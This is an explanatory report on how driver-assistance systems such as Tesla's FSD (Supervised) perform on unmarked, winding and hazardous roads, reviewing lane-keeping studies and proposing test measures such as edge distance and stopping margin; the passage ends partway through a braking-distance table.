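# Evaluating driver-assistance systems on hazardous and unmarked roads, and the role of human supervision

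## Driver-assistance systems and the task left to the driver

A driver-assistance system is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for the journey. Carmakers first built these systems for motorways, where painted lines mark the lane and a barrier keeps oncoming traffic away. Some systems now also drive on unmarked roads, which have no painted centre or edge lines, and owners film them on gravel tracks and narrow mountain passes. These films are most of the public evidence of how the software performs on such roads. They are hard to interpret because every drive also had a human driver, whose corrections may be why nothing went wrong.

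### Who has to notice

SAE International, a large association of vehicle engineers, defines the six commonly used levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard divides driving into steering, speed control, watching and reacting to the surroundings, and the fallback, which means taking over or stopping safely when equipment breaks or the system can no longer handle the road. The levels differ in who does each part, and on a road with no lines the main difference is who has to notice that something has gone wrong.

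Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road and respond to events the system cannot handle. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both at once, but neither can recognise or respond to every event. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout on the levels, tells drivers that "You must constantly supervise these support features", even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

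A Level 3 system does all the driving within stated conditions. It must detect when it is about to leave those conditions and issue a request to intervene while it can still drive for at least several seconds. Until then, the human need not watch the road but must be able to respond. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can react to without having watched it. A Level 4 system needs no human response because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 extends that to every road and condition a typically skilled driver could manage.

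The levels also differ in whether the system enforces its own limits, which matters a great deal on rough roads. Makers design Level 3 and 4 systems to operate only within their limits, but the standard does not call for this at Levels 1 and 2. A Level 2 system may keep steering on a road its maker did not design it for, and the driver also has to recognise when this happens.

A maker assigns a system's level according to the role it designed for the human, and SAE International states that no set of tests can verify that level. A Level 5 system would not drop to Level 4 because of one road it could not drive. By the same reasoning, a Level 2 car is still Level 2 if it crosses a mountain pass without the driver touching the controls.

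| Type of system | SAE level | Where it works | Who must notice a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping assist | 1, or 2 with adaptive cruise control; none if it only nudges | Roads with lines a camera can find | The driver |
| Hands-off highway system | 2 | Highways the maker has selected | The driver, with hands free and eyes on the road |
| FSD (Supervised) | 2 | Most roads, according to Tesla | The driver |
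| Driverless taxi | 4 | A mapped service area | The system |

The term "lane keeping assist" is used for two different functions. SAE International uses it for a momentary correction near the edge of the lane, which it excludes from its levels of driving automation. Researchers and carmakers also use it for continuous steering along the middle of the lane, which is a Level 1 function. Hands-off highway systems such as Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

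FSD (Supervised) is Tesla's system for city streets and highways. TechSpot contrasts it with Waymo, whose Level 4 cars carry no human driver within mapped areas. But Tesla also runs a Robotaxi service in eight cities. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's November release notes, which describe a vision component that the taxis and customer cars share. Related software can thus have different automation levels, depending on whether the maker relies on a person to catch its mistakes.

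### Steering with lines and without them

In a conventional lane-line system, a forward camera films the road, and software searches each image for painted lines and estimates their distance and curvature. A planner draws a path, normally midway between the lines. A controller then calculates how much to turn the wheel and commands a torque from the steering motor, within the manufacturer's safety limits.

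*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings from ordinary cars to show that each step can fail separately. On a pale road with white lines, which gave the camera little contrast, one car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left as a truck passed on that side, and the driver had to take over. At a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lines clearly but still drifted 0.4 metres when the right-hand side of the lane changed, which suggests a fault in the planner. The same model ran 1.2 metres wide on a sharp left-hand bend because its steering did not build up fast enough. The researchers suspect that the cause was a limit on torque or on how quickly the wheel may turn. *OpenLKA* (2025), which introduced the dataset behind this work, reports that such systems also lose the lane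 or switch off at intersections.

On a road without painted lines, the first step has no markings to detect, so the planner has no lane to centre the car in. The system may then switch off or fail to start. A worse outcome is that it mistakes a shadow or the edge of the road for a lane line.

An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one neural network, which takes in video and outputs either a path or steering and speed directly. Developers don't have to write rules about lane lines. They train the network on large amounts of recorded driving, adjusting it until its output resembles what competent drivers did in the same scenes. If drivers in the recordings kept to one side of a hedged lane or followed the wheel tracks in gravel, the network can learn to use the hedge and the tracks. Some systems can now drive on unmarked roads because lane markings are only one of several cues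 they use.

That claim does not go as far as saying road markings no longer matter. Tesla describes FSD (Supervised) as "end-to-end", but still writes in the owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the system depends on its cameras detecting road markings, traffic lights and stop signs. It adds that recent map data improves accuracy. The network also has no effect on the car's tyres or on how much grip a gravel bend offers.

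End-to-end networks can also make mistakes harder to investigate. Wang and colleagues could separate a detection problem from a steering problem because the car's internal data network carried a signal for each. An end-to-end network need not produce a separate lane-line signal, though some do. For example, openpilot, an open-source driving program from comma.ai, reports its confidence in each line, and the researchers used it as their benchmark. A video of a Tesla's display is a poor substitute for such a signal as evidence of what the software did or did not detect, because Tesla cautions that the displayed picture of the surroundings may leave out things the system takes into account.

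### Four terms, with a road for each

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, including road type, speed, weather, light, and features such as lane markings. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway system that requires clear lane markings. Where they are worn for a short stretch, the system continues by using a map or following the car in front. If they are missing for longer, it prompts the driver to take over. Tesla intends Autosteer, one of its older functions, for similar conditions, namely multi-lane roads with clear markings. However, Autosteer is a Level 2 function and may not prevent a driver from using it on a single-track road.

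An intervention is any action by the supervising driver that overrides the system, whether or not the action was needed. If the driver brakes for a van coming round a blind bend on a narrow lane, for example, the record of the drive doesn't show whether the software would have braked half a second later or not at all.

A disengagement occurs when the system switches off, either because of something the driver does or on its own. Some disengagements are also interventions, but each can happen without the other. In a Tesla, braking or turning the wheel is both. Pressing the accelerator when the car is slow to enter a gap is only an intervention, because it overrides the car's speed but leaves the system on. Slush over a camera can switch the system off before the driver has done anything. Tesla then tells the driver to take control of the steering immediately, whereas a Level 3 system has to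 give the driver several seconds to take over.

In a silent failure, the system gives the driver no warning. The drift on the pale road would be a silent failure if the dashboard had kept showing a detected lane. Outsiders often cannot check what the dashboard showed. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of such displays, used data from 41 car models, only 16 of which transmitted the displayed lane status in a form the researchers could decode.

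Definitions of "failure" differ. SAE International uses "system failure" only for malfunctions. It excludes temporary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or 2 system, such as briefly losing a faded lane line. Wang and colleagues count any deviation of more than 0.65 metres from the lane centre as a critical failure, along with any disengagement, including when the system switches itself off because it cannot find the road.

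### What is on sale in December 2026

FSD (Supervised) has been on general sale in the United States for years. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders on 3 December that it has 1.7 million paying customers across all markets (Teslarati, *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on*, 2026). Version 15 reached a first group of owners on 21 November, and Musk has promised a wide release in December, so nearly all filmed drives show version 14 or older. Tesla claims that the new version improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Its release notes don't include the counts or method behind that number, so the number should carry little weight until they do.

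European countries have been approving Tesla's Full Self-Driving one by one. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026, and a table in Tesla Mag's *FSD en Europe et en France* (2026) shows that ten other countries had recognised it by 20 November. Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026) reports that Italy followed that same day. France and Germany have not approved the system. Member states may decide for the whole European Union at a meeting on 15 December, where approval needs at least 15 states with 65 percent of the population. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla FSD Gets Green Light In Finland* reports that the German transport ministry had objected to the name Full Self-Driving as misleading for a product that does not take over the driving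 task. In the same report, a specialist at the Finnish transport agency says that snow, slush or dirt on the cameras may limit the system.

Reports conflict on the availability of Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in China. Tesla listed the country among the system's markets in May, and Engadget's *Tesla brings Full Self-Driving to China* (2026) relied on that list. But according to a Reuters report of 4 December, published in The Standard as *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*, Chinese owners had been limited to highway assistance until then, and city driving was due to reach eligible cars in batches over two to six weeks. The later account is more detailed and probably correct. The approval covers only cars with Tesla's newer computer, and drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. BYD and several brands that work with Huawei already offer supervised city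 driving in China.

It is still unclear whether a buyer may use the system on an unmarked mountain road. Tesla tells owners that FSD (Supervised) works on "most roadways", and its manual pages on the system and its limits mention neither gravel nor unpainted roads. The limits they do list come close to describing such a road. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, in the edition for the Netherlands, lists narrow roads with oncoming cars, blind corners, tight curves taken fast, and animals. It also warns that the car may choose a speed unsuited to a poor surface, fog, snow or ice, and that low light, rain or direct sun can significantly degrade performance. The American edition has much the same list, and both editions warn that the car can swerve suddenly in conditions that look normal. These warnings do not prohibit using the system in such conditions, and they leave the driver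 to decide whether to engage it.

### What a test can be about

A test on a hazardous or unmarked road can examine the software, the driver, or the two together, and each requires a different design. To test the software, a trained driver should intervene only at a limit fixed beforehand, and the car's behavior up to that point must be recorded. To test the driver, the tester stages an error on a closed track or in a simulator, with an ordinary person who does not know when it is coming. The joint test is closest to daily use. It follows ordinary owners on real roads and counts how often the car leaves its path or hits something. The two together can do better than the software alone if drivers catch its errors, but they can also do worse than the same people driving unaided if drivers stop watching because the car almost always takes the bend correctly.

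## What makes a road difficult for the software, and what makes it dangerous

A road's difficulty is how likely driver-assistance software is to make an error on it, and its danger is how much harm an error would do. The danger of a mountain road is obvious on film because the drop is visible. But the drop does not make the lane harder to follow, and the road may be quite easy for the software.

| Road | Chance of an error | Result of drifting 0.8 metres |
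|---|---|---|
| Cliff road with dark asphalt and a fresh edge line | Low | A wheel may go over the edge |
| Pale concrete highway with white lines | High | The car crosses into the next lane at speed |
| Quiet dirt track | High for a lane-line system, unknown for an end-to-end one | The car brushes the grass |
| One-lane pass with traffic in both directions | High | The car hits rock or an oncoming car, or leaves the road |

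In the recordings of Wang and colleagues, one car drifted towards a passing truck on a pale highway, a kind of road few drivers would call hazardous. On the dirt track, an error at 20 km/h usually does little harm. The one-lane pass is also difficult because a car that stays exactly in the middle of the road can still be in the wrong place when another car comes round the corner.

Drifting is more dangerous in a narrow lane. A car 1.9 metres wide has about 0.7 metres to spare on each side in a 3.35-metre lane, the nominal width in *OpenLKA*. In a 2.5-metre lane it has only 0.3 metres, so a half-metre drift that would stay inside the wider lane puts a wheel over the edge. Any fixed limit on drift therefore measures difficulty better than it measures danger.

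### The OpenLKA failure study

The most detailed evidence on difficulty comes from Wang and colleagues, who searched the OpenLKA recordings for moments when lane keeping went wrong. The recordings included more than 200 hours from Florida, where drivers used lane keeping as much as they safely could, and more than 80 hours from volunteers in over 30 regions. A separate windscreen camera, running openpilot's vision software, estimated the distance to the lane line on each side of the car. Half the difference between those distances is the car's deviation from the centre of the lane.

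A recording went into the failure set if the car deviated by more than 0.25 metres or the system disengaged. The researchers then drew a random sample of normal driving, of similar size, for comparison. In the January 2025 edition of *OpenLKA*, 0.25 metres was the 75th percentile of deviation, so driving above that threshold is unusual but not necessarily unsafe. The researchers treat 0.65 metres as critical, because a car that far off centre in a 3.35-metre lane has its wheels almost on the line.

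On nearly straight roads with clear lines, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre. Each failure came from perception, planning or control.

Perception failed on the pale highway, where the car's own signal flickered between no line, a faint line and a lane departure. Heavy rain had a similar effect in the January edition, where a car drifted more than a metre to the right and the system switched off. In another recording, worn edge lines made a car deviate by 0.8 metres.

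The Hyundai Ioniq 5's planning failed at a merge, but a Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split in two, even though such places often cause detection errors. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Mach-E's planner follows whichever line stays unchanged. If so, the same lane markings can be difficult for one car and easy for another.

Control failed when the Ioniq 5 ran wide on a sharp bend.

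Faded markings, low contrast between the lines and the road surface, and sharp curves were the most common single factors in the failure set. Faded markings were a much bigger problem when combined with poor light, bad weather or complicated road layouts. *OpenLKA* attributes more than 60 percent of recorded disengagements to conditions that made the lines hard to detect. Its January edition also describes a test on a closed road with a sharp curve and worn lines. Nobody intervened, and the car crossed into the oncoming lane and began to veer off the road.

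These shares show what the failures had in common, but not how much each condition raises the chance of one. Estimating that would require knowing how far the cars drove on faded lines without trouble. The choice of roads also affects the shares, because the Florida team deliberately looked for demanding routes and a flat state has few mountain bends. The deviation was also measured with a camera that detects lane lines. Openpilot's confidence was low on the pale highway too, so the measurement was least reliable in the conditions most important to the test.

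Wang and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict failures from speed, curvature, markings, weather and light. In the model, the risk of deviation rises markedly on bends with a radius below about 167 metres, and reliability declines above 60.7 miles per hour (98 km/h). An agency could use these thresholds to choose roads for inspection, but they are not safety limits for a particular car, because the model combines data from many makes.

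### What a bend requires of the steering

The same study fits a straight line to the relationship between deviation and curvature:

d = −8.327κ + 0.214

Here d is the deviation in metres and κ is the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. The minus sign means the car drifts towards the outside of the bend. Curvature accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the fitted points (R² = 0.673).

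This predicts surprisingly little drift. The January edition gives the curvature per metre, so a bend with a 100-metre radius has a curvature of 0.01, and the slope adds only 8 centimetres of drift, less than the constant of 21 centimetres that Wang and colleagues call a normal offset. The line would predict the 1.2 metres by which the Ioniq 5 ran wide only on a bend with a radius of 6 to 8 metres, close to the tightest circle most cars can drive.

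A mistake in the units could explain part of the gap. The January edition treats curvature below 0.05 as normal driving, but 0.05 per metre is a hairpin with a radius of 20 metres. The later paper uses a limit of 0.001. If the true scale differed by a factor of ten, the 100-metre bend would add 83 centimetres, much closer to the recorded failures. But the January edition reports a deviation of almost 1.5 metres at curvatures above 0.05, where its slope gives about 0.4 metres. A units mistake cannot explain that difference, because both numbers use the same scale.

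It is more likely that the line describes an average and the 1.2-metre departure was an extreme case. The researchers fitted points from around the middle of each bend and left out speed, which has a large effect. The sideways acceleration a car needs to follow a bend is

a = v²/R

where v is the speed and R is the radius. At 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, a radius of 30 metres needs 3.3 m/s². A bend of 120 metres needs just as much at 72 km/h, although its curvature is only a quarter as large. A fit that uses curvature alone puts these two bends far apart. It is good evidence that cars drift outwards more on sharper bends, but a poor way to predict what will happen on a hairpin.

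UN Regulation No. 79, the international rule on steering equipment, allows makers of passenger cars to design continuous lane centring for a lateral acceleration of at most 3 m/s². A car taking the 30-metre hairpin at 36 km/h exceeds this limit and would have to slow to about 34 km/h. Limits for corrective steering near the edge of a lane are lower. *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* (2025), a study from Vilnius, reports that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, allows 1.0 m/s² in its test of that function, which would limit speed on the hairpin to about 20 km/h. European rules require corrective steering only from 70 to 130 km/h, so a car can meet them without being able to steer round a hairpin.

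A road that tilts 5 percent towards the inside of the bend supplies about 0.5 m/s² of the sideways acceleration the car needs, and a road that tilts outwards by the same amount adds about 0.5 m/s² to what it needs. Mountain roads and gravel tracks can tilt either way.

Steering torque must also build up quickly enough. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for the same change in curvature along the road, the required rate of increase in torque grows with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed makes it eight times as large. If, for two seconds, this limit leaves a car's lateral acceleration 0.6 m/s² below what the bend requires, the car runs ½ × 0.6 × 2² = 1.2 metres wide. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a brief shortage of steering is enough to produce the departure in the recording.

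Skilled drivers reduce the problem by choosing a different path. In the recordings, they moved towards the inside of a bend, which left room for error on the way out, while lane keeping assist held to the centre and drifted outwards. Wang and colleagues say that Tesla's FSD can adjust its steering on curves and move away from large vehicles, but they give no measurements. Slowing down is simpler and works for any system that controls speed well.

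### Measurements on two-lane rural roads

Evidence from rural roads in Europe supports the Florida findings on markings and curves. Cafiso and Pappalardo (2020), in *Safety effectiveness and performance of lane support systems*, found that the daylight brightness of the markings and the curvature of the road were the main predictors of a fault. In daylight on dry two-lane roads, they detected faults in 2 percent of road sections on average, but in 8 percent of sections with a radius under 200 metres. They note that curves tighter than this are common in the mountains.

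The evidence on speed is mixed. Cafiso and Pappalardo found no significant effect in their 2020 study, whereas *Experimental analysis of road characteristics impact*, a later study of two-lane rural roads published through Delft University of Technology, identifies both speed and curvature as important. In *Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System*, Chaudhary (2021) tested two unnamed cars on Dutch roads between towns. One detected lines better above 80 km/h, and both failed on sharp curves with a complex profile. These results may be compatible, because makers design many systems for main-road speeds, so detection can improve with speed even as each bend becomes harder to steer.

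*A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads* (López, Moll and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing driver assistance on a winding mountain road, although its roads had good markings. One driver took a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan along 159 kilometres of road near Valencia in both directions. The researchers divided the roads into 33 segments and recorded how much of each segment the cars covered with the system engaged. They left out disengagements they suspected were due to poor markings, so that the results would reflect the shape of the road.

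The researchers measured how winding a segment was by adding up the angles of its bends, in gon, and dividing by its length. A full circle is 400 gon. Below 100 gon per kilometre, the systems stayed engaged for more than 90 percent of the distance. Above 400, where the bends add up to more than a full circle every kilometre, the median estimate of that share fell below 25 percent, with a plausible range of 13 to 37 percent.

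Both systems disengaged below 65 km/h, so neither would have been steering on a hairpin taken at 36 km/h. The newer car also slowed down for difficult bends, so some of the lost engagement may come from the minimum speed rather than from trouble following the lane.

López and colleagues judge the middle range, from 100 to 250 gon per kilometre, to be the most hazardous. The system works there for 60 to 90 percent of the distance, long enough for a driver to trust it and be surprised when it stops. On the most winding segments, it is off so often that the driver does most of the steering anyway. The most difficult roads for the software may therefore not be the most dangerous for the people in the car. The study did not count crashes, so its hazard ranking is an inference about drivers, though a plausible one.

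Lane width also mattered in two Dutch tests. Reddy, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, tested a Volkswagen e-Golf and a Toyota Auris on two routes of about 600 kilometres in North Holland. The Volkswagen, which steered itself, moved further left, towards oncoming traffic on two-way roads, on left-hand curves and in lanes narrower than 2.5 metres. One of Chaudhary's cars could not detect lanes narrower than 3 metres. Reddy and colleagues also cite an earlier pilot in which lane keeping never worked in lanes of 2.5 metres or less and always worked in lanes of 2.75 metres or more. Errors are therefore more likely in narrow lanes, where the car also has less room to drift before leaving its lane.

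### Crests, slopes and loose surfaces

A crest makes a road harder for the software because the camera cannot see the road beyond it or any lines there. López and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Level 2 car had trouble on crests where the gradient changed by at least one percentage point every 30 metres. In their own model, the average sharpness of crests and dips had no clear effect. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because an average over a whole segment could easily hide one sharp crest.

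A crest or blind corner is dangerous because of what may be on the other side. On a one-lane road, two approaching cars must each be able to stop within half the distance over which they can see one another. Suppose they can see one another from 40 metres away and both are travelling at 36 km/h. Each travels 10 metres in a reaction time of one second. If the gravel allows braking at 5 m/s², each needs another 10 metres to stop, which uses up all the space. Only a lower speed helps, however well the car steers, and the car must slow down before the other vehicle appears.

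A steep descent makes this worse. On a 15 percent gradient, gravity reduces the car's deceleration by about 1.5 m/s², so it needs about 24 metres to stop instead of 20. At 25 km/h it would need only 14. Software that interprets the bend correctly but doesn't account for the slope can still let the car arrive too fast.

Loose surfaces limit steering in the same way. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can accelerate the car by at most about 2.9 m/s² in any direction, less than the 3.3 m/s² that the hairpin needs at 36 km/h. The car would slide even if the steering motor turned the wheels far enough. A camera may detect the colour or texture of gravel, but it cannot directly measure grip, which can vary from one bend to the next.

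There is little evidence on how driver-assistance systems handle these conditions. The January edition of *OpenLKA* reports that a steep slope combined with a sharp curve often led to poor steering and sometimes to failure, but it gives no failure rate or gradient. The Spanish and Italian measurements cover lane support but not grip on gravel.

### Glare, fog, dust and night

Road lines can be easier to detect at night than by day. One of Chaudhary's cars detected them significantly better at night. Road paint often contains reflective material that sends headlamp light back towards the car, so the lines can stand out more than they do under a bright sky. Rain can remove that advantage. Both cars in the test by Reddy and colleagues detected lines least well at night in the rain under streetlights, probably because wet asphalt reflects the lamps and reduces the contrast between the lines and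 the road. The field studies reviewed in *Silence Is Not Assurance* also suggest that reflectivity, contrast and rainfall affect detection.

An unmarked road has no reflective paint, so the results for night driving on marked roads may not apply. Headlamps light the surface ahead, but they may not reach the edge of a track around a bend. Low sun causes trouble on both kinds of road. In the January edition of *OpenLKA*, glare produced false detections and erratic steering. The dataset also covers fog, but the paper reports no separate result for it.

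Dust is a particular problem on dry gravel because another vehicle usually raises it. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a collection of sensor recordings for research on autonomous driving, includes farm drives, half of which were deliberately recorded while following another vehicle. The dust clouds made it harder to detect objects and work out the car's own position. Dust also increases the danger because it can hide a stopped vehicle.

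Fog, dust and darkness shorten the distance at which an obstacle is visible, so the stopping calculation for a blind corner also applies to a straight road. A system may follow the track well while driving too fast to stop in time. Crashes in poor visibility also raise the question of whether the driver received a warning.

### Animals, cyclists and oncoming cars

Studies of lane support measure a car's position between two lines, so they provide almost no evidence on animals or cyclists. A deer at the roadside does not affect lane detection, and a car could score perfectly on every measure of lane deviation and still hit it. Animals and cyclists make a road more dangerous, and they also create a difficulty separate from lane detection, because the software has to detect them, predict their movement and, on a narrow road, decide whether there is room to pass.

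In the OpenLKA recordings, human drivers moved away from oncoming cars, while lane keeping assist stayed in the centre of its lane. Staying centred is acceptable on a wide road, but it is an error on a road too narrow for both cars to do so, even though the measured deviation from the lane centre would be zero.

Where there is no room for two cars to pass, one has to stop before the narrow part or reverse to a wider place. Which one gives way may depend on local custom, the gradient or which car has a passing place closer behind it. The most dangerous mistake a system could make on such a road is to keep going when it should give way, and a test that records only steering errors would miss it.

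### Roads that have no lines at all

Almost all the measurements above come from roads with lines, even if those lines were faded, pale or wet. A system that relies on lane lines and detects faint ones poorly will presumably do no better where there are none, but the results are little evidence of how well an end-to-end system can follow the edge of a gravel track.

The Vilnius researchers studied gaps in the markings. In their simulation, a car with lane keeping assist approached a bend at 60 km/h. It stayed on the road when the lines disappeared for 19.5 metres, but with a gap of 20.7 metres it failed to detect them again and left its lane. *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* concludes that typical systems become unreliable with a gap of about 20 metres, but one software model and two slightly different bends are too little evidence for that conclusion.

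The road tests in the same study are more convincing. The researchers drove three cars three or four times over a gently curving road with damaged markings, when the surface was wet and snow lay at the side. In one or two out of four drives, lane keeping failed and the driver had to correct the car suddenly. Isolated failures also occurred when the road was dry. A single drive would quite likely have succeeded, which would have been misleading. Reddy and colleagues cite another field test in which the highest-risk situations, including city streets without markings, were all outside the system's operational design domain.

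Most research on unpaved roads concerns developing new perception software. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes these roads as relatively unexplored for driver assistance. For the study, researchers collected and labelled images from dirt roads in the Brazilian state of Bahia and from an off-road test track, including scenes at night and in rain and dust. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces ORAD-3D, a larger dataset that includes gravel roads, farmland and woodland. Its benchmark tasks include finding the free space in an image where a vehicle could drive and planning a path with only rough GPS guidance.

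These tasks are closer than lane detection to what a driver does on a gravel track. *Boreas Road Trip* adds long stretches of dirt and gravel road with speed limits of up to 80 km/h. Its team drove the farm routes on two days a month apart, and the vegetation and machinery had changed so much by the second day that it was harder to match the car's position to the earlier recordings. Such datasets can show whether a perception program recognises a track, but not whether a car on sale today would stay on it.

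*OpenLKA* might have filled part of this gap, but its January edition reports no separate results for the gravel roads, dirt roads and absent markings it lists among its test conditions. Its main measure, deviation from the lane centre, would not work there because it requires a line on each side. On an unmarked road, researchers first have to decide where the car should be, which depends on the ruts, the road edge and the oncoming traffic.

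## What to measure on each test run

One way to choose measures for a road is to consider how a car could crash there. On a one-lane gravel road above a drop, a wheel could go over the edge. The car could take a blind bend too fast to stop for fallen rocks, or react too late to a cyclist in plain view. It could meet a van where neither has room to pass. It could also skid after steering sharply on loose stones, or continue into fog when a careful driver would have stopped.

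Most test runs will end without a crash, so counting crashes gives a tester very little to compare. But before each kind of crash, a safety margin shrinks, such as the width of road beside the wheel or the distance left for braking. A tester can measure these margins on every run.

| Measure | Definition | Unit | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge distance | Gap between the outer wheel and the edge of the drivable surface | Metres | Camera above each front wheel, or satellite positioning accurate to centimetres and a survey of the edge |
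| Stopping margin | Distance in view minus the distance the car needs to stop | Metres | Speed and position log, 3D survey of the road, brake test on the same surface |
| Detection distance | Distance to a person, animal or car when the system first responds to it | Metres | Target at a known position, brake and steering signals |
| Conduct at a narrow place | Which car gives way, where, and how close the two come | Outcome, metres, seconds | Second car with a scripted driver, position logs in both |
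| Steering smoothness | How fast sideways acceleration changes | m/s³ | Motion sensor and steering-angle signal |
| Refusal or safe stop | Whether the system declines to start, or stops, once conditions pass a limit fixed beforehand | Yes or no, and metres driven past the limit | Visibility markers, log of when the system is on |

Measurement should stop as soon as the supervising driver intervenes, because from then on the driver controls the car's position and speed. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) tests driving software in simulation and similarly ends each evaluation at the first collision or when the car leaves the road.

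### Distance to the edge

*State of the Art*, a review by Wei, Pfeffer and Edelmann of how researchers assess lane keeping, lists deviation from the lane centre among the most common measures. An unmarked road has no lines from which to calculate that centre. The middle of the driving surface is a poor substitute on a two-way road, because a car there could collide head-on with oncoming traffic. The best position also shifts with bends, ruts and traffic. *UnsDrive* (2026), a paper on driving software for such places, describes the task as reasoning about free space, the shape of the ground and whether a vehicle can cross it.

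Shen, Li and colleagues (2023) offer a better starting point in *A New Scoring Method for the Evaluation of Vehicle Road Departure Detection*. Their method scores systems that warn the driver or steer when a car is about to run off the road. Because many roads have no edge line, they define departure as crossing the boundary between the even, paved surface and the rough, unpaved roadside.

The part of the car they measure from depends on the kind of edge. At a flat edge, such as grass or gravel, they use the outside of the tyre, since the car can roll across. At a guardrail or concrete barrier, they use the outermost part of the body, which would hit first. On a mountain ledge, a tester would need both, measuring from the tyre on the drop side and from the mirror on the rock wall side.

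To earn the steering points, a system must start to steer before the tyre is 0.1 metres past a flat edge, or before the body is within 0.1 metres of a barrier. For the warning, both limits are 0.2 metres. Shen and colleagues base these limits on the Euro NCAP protocol for lane support. A tyre 0.1 metres onto the grass does little harm, but where the road ends in a drop, the limit has to lie inside the edge.

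The method scores where the steering begins, so a car that reacts 0.09 metres past the edge gets full steering points even if it then runs another half-metre onto the verge. It also averages the scores of repeated runs, so a car that passed three runs and failed the fourth completely would keep 75 percent of the points. On a dangerous road, the car's smallest distance from the edge in each run is more useful than the starting point of the correction or an average.

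A gravel track has no pavement edge, so the tester has to mark the edge of the drivable surface before the runs. This edge may be a strip rather than a line. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* labels a "boundary transition zone" separately from safe road, and a tester could similarly mark where the firm surface ends and where a wheel would sink or drop. A car 0.2 metres from the outer mark may already have a tyre in soft gravel. If two people mark the road independently, the difference between their lines shows how precise the measure can be.

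Edge distance does not show how quickly the gap is closing. For this, Wei and colleagues give the time to line crossing, which works equally well with an edge:

t = d / (v sin ψ)

Here d is the distance to the edge, v is the car's speed and ψ is the angle between its heading and the edge. At 30 km/h and half a metre from the edge, a car pointing 2 degrees outwards would cross the edge in 1.7 seconds, and one pointing 6 degrees outwards would cross it in 0.6 seconds. The formula assumes a straight edge and a steady heading, so it would raise false alarms on a hairpin, where every car briefly points at the outer edge.

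Edge distance is most misleading when a car drives down the middle of a two-way road, as far as possible from both edges but badly placed for oncoming traffic. The tester should therefore record the gap on each side and the smallest distance to other road users. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* includes that smallest distance and the furthest the car strays from a recorded path, but treats both as diagnostic figures for which neither higher nor lower is better. This is sensible because a large distance to other road users may only mean that the road was empty.

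Measures from software research can omit the road edge. The usual collision rate for nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, covers predicted collisions with other road users but not paths that leave the road. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds the rate at which paths cross the mapped boundary. For an existing planner, that rate was 2.85 percent over three seconds, and some of the crossings were on simple straight roads.

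Another common score takes the area that software labels as road and the true road area, and divides their overlap by the total area they cover together. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this score weak at revealing shifted boundaries. If software places a 2.5-metre-wide lane 0.3 metres too far to one side, it still scores 79 percent, but a 1.9-metre-wide car centred in the misplaced lane has a wheel on the real lane's edge.

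### Stopping within the distance in view

A record of collisions will rarely show that a car takes blind bends too fast, because the road beyond is usually empty. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated this problem at a crest where the distance in view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. They compared three versions of a planner with a target speed of 54 km/h. The version that considered only visible traffic held its speed and could not stop when a stationary car came into view. With no car there, it drove over the crest smoothly and without a collision.

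The stopping margin shows the error in both cases. At each point on the road, the tester subtracts the distance the car needs to stop from the distance it can see, then reports the smallest result. If that is negative, the car could not always have stopped within the distance it could see and was relying on the road being empty.

Stopping distance consists of reaction distance and braking distance. For braking, Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024) sets out the formula in the Danish road standards, which in metres and seconds is

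d = v² / (2g(μ + s))

where v is the speed in metres per second, g is 9.81 m/s², μ is the friction coefficient and s is the gradient, positive uphill and negative downhill. On a level road, a friction coefficient of 0.35 allows a deceleration of 0.35 g.

Lickskillet Road in Colorado, a mile of dirt with many blind corners, shows how much the gradient affects braking distance. DeMattia, in *Can Tesla FSD Take You Up The Steepest Dirt Road In America*, puts its average gradient at 14.2 percent and its steepest at 18 percent. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, v² is 69.4. On the steepest part, friction and gradient add to 0.53 uphill, so the car needs 69.4 / (19.62 × 0.53), or about 7 metres, to stop. Downhill, subtracting the gradient from the friction leaves 0.17, so the car needs about 21 metres.

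| Direction | Braking from 30 km/h | Reaction distance at 1 second | Total | Highest safe speed with 25 metres in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 18 percent | 7 m | 8 m | 15 m | 42 km/h |
| Level | 10 m | 8 m | 18 m | 36 km/h |
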